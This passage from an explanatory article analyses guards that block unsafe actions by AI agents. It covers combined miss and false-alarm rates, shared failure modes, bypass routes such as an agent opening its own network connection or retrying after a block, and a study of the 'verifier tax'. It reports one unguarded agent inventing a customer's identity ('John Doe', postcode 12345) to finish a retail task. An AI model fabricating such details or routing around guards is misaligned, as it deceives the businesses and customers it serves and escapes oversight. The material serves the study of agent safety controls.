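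Critics can also object that nobody knows how to define "harm" precisely. Defenders can reply that narrow tasks have manageable specifications, that AI can help write them, and that most other approaches to AI safety also need a formal goal. The last point shows that the difficulty is widespread but doesn't solve it. Dantas and colleagues report a benchmark on which GPT-4o translated descriptions of planning problems into a formal language. About 96% of its translations were grammatically valid, but only 25% had the right meaning. Newer models probably do better, but a proof would not reveal the remaining errors.

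The proposal predicted in 2024 that AI would take over much of the work of writing proofs. AI agents have since written a working compression library and proved it correct, which supports that prediction. The world model and the specification are now the harder parts.

### What a second guard adds

Suppose that one guard misses 10% of harmful actions and another misses 20%, and that either can block an action. The share that gets past both is

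0.10 × (share of the first guard's misses that the second also misses)

If the first guard misses 10% of harmful actions, the second misses 20%, and their misses are independent, 2% of harmful actions get past both. If the second guard misses half of what the first misses, 5% get through. If it misses everything the first misses, 10% get through and the second guard adds no protection.

False alarms add up instead. With rates of 2% and 3%, a harmless action passes only if neither guard objects, so the combined rate for independent guards is

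1 − (0.98 × 0.97) = 4.94%

If 100 of 10,000 actions were harmful, the pair would miss between 2 and 10 of them and block about 489 harmless actions. The better guard alone would miss 10 and block 198. If an action were blocked only when both guards flagged it, the pair would block about 6 harmless actions but miss 28 harmful ones.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* makes a similar calculation for redundant components and also notes that it requires independence. Several things can make two guards miss the same actions:

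- **The same false input.** At Bybit, the staff's web page showed a harmless transfer, so a simulator and a rule check that both relied on that page would both have approved it.
- **The same omission.** If one team writes the list of bad outcomes and the rules, a danger that nobody considered is missing from both.
- **The same model.** Two guards that use one language model as their judge may share its mistakes, for instance about whether "clean up" permits a deletion.
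- **The same position.** An agent's program that opens its own network connection bypasses every guard at the tool gateway.
- **Deliberate selection.** An attacker who knows both guards can look for an action that passes both.

Ray (2026) proves in *What Can Be Enforced?* that, for a fixed stream of proposed actions, no combination of guards that use the same information can do better than the best possible test on that information. Two flawed guards may still do better together than either does alone, but adding more judges of the same text eventually stops helping. A sandbox report or a trusted order database can raise the limit because it supplies new facts.

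The arithmetic also treats each action as a separate event, but an agent can try again after a block. If every attempt had an independent 2% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of ten would get through is about 18%. Real attempts are not independent, and a block may lead the agent to a safe alternative. Ray shows that once blocks change what an agent proposes next, error rates measured on recorded runs may not predict how the guard will perform in use.

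### Time, tokens and completed tasks

Rules and small learned models add little delay. ProbGuard takes less than 50 milliseconds per decision in household tasks and about 100 milliseconds in driving. Approval by a language model, as in Caper, takes seconds. Requiring predictions raised token use more than sixfold in digital tasks. A combined guard can save some time and tokens by skipping the simulation for actions that a rule has already blocked. None of the 38 studies that Dantas and colleagues review reports how much the checks lengthen a whole task.

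Their August 2026 survey gives most weight to a drawback called the "verifier tax". The term comes from *The Verifier Tax*, in which Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026) ran two small open models on 165 airline and retail tasks. In the guarded version, one copy of the model planned each step, another proposed the action and a third checked it against the policy. After three rejections in a row, the system let the last proposal through, although this happened in fewer than 1.5% of guarded runs.

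This is the study mentioned earlier in which a guard blocked 94% of unsafe actions but agents rarely completed a task both correctly and safely. The survey presents this as evidence that enforcement reduces safe success. The study's own figures do not show a reduction, because the agents almost never succeeded safely without the verifier either:

| Model and setting | Completed, no guard (%) | Completed, guarded (%) | Completed safely, no guard (%) | Completed safely, guarded (%) | Increase in tokens |
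|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7 | 23.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.8-fold |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2 | 21.5 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 2.6-fold |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7 | 25.3 | 0.7 | 4.7 | 2.2-fold |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9 | 5.5 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 2.0-fold |

Token use does increase, though the planning step accounts for part of the increase. The study also shows that results can be unsafe even when the interception rate is high. Nearly all of GPT-OSS-20B's completed retail tasks still broke a rule, mostly because the agent had made up a customer's details. In one unguarded run, a customer did not want to share personal information, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the shop's system accepted it. Sah and colleagues recommend replacing a language model's judgement with a fixed check that every identifier came from an earlier tool result.

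Dantas and colleagues warn that the finding rests on a single unreplicated study. They rate its certainty "Very Low", the bottom grade on a scale borrowed from medicine, meaning the true figures are likely to be substantially different. Agents showed a similar gap between completing tasks and completing them safely on two other benchmarks, but on one of these the gap was considerably smaller for an agent designed for safety.

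Other results suggest that the effect of blocking on task success depends on what happens after the block. The survey describes Agent-C, which makes the model generate a permitted tool call in place of a forbidden one. With GPT-5, this raised compliance from 83.7% to 100% and task success from 66.1% to 70.6%. NOMOS also increased safe completion of airline tasks, just by refusing forbidden changes. Dantas and colleagues suggest warning early about uncertain risks and blocking only clear and serious violations. ProbGuard's household results offer some support, since its warnings prevented about two-thirds of unsafe runs and preserved four-fifths of the completed tasks.
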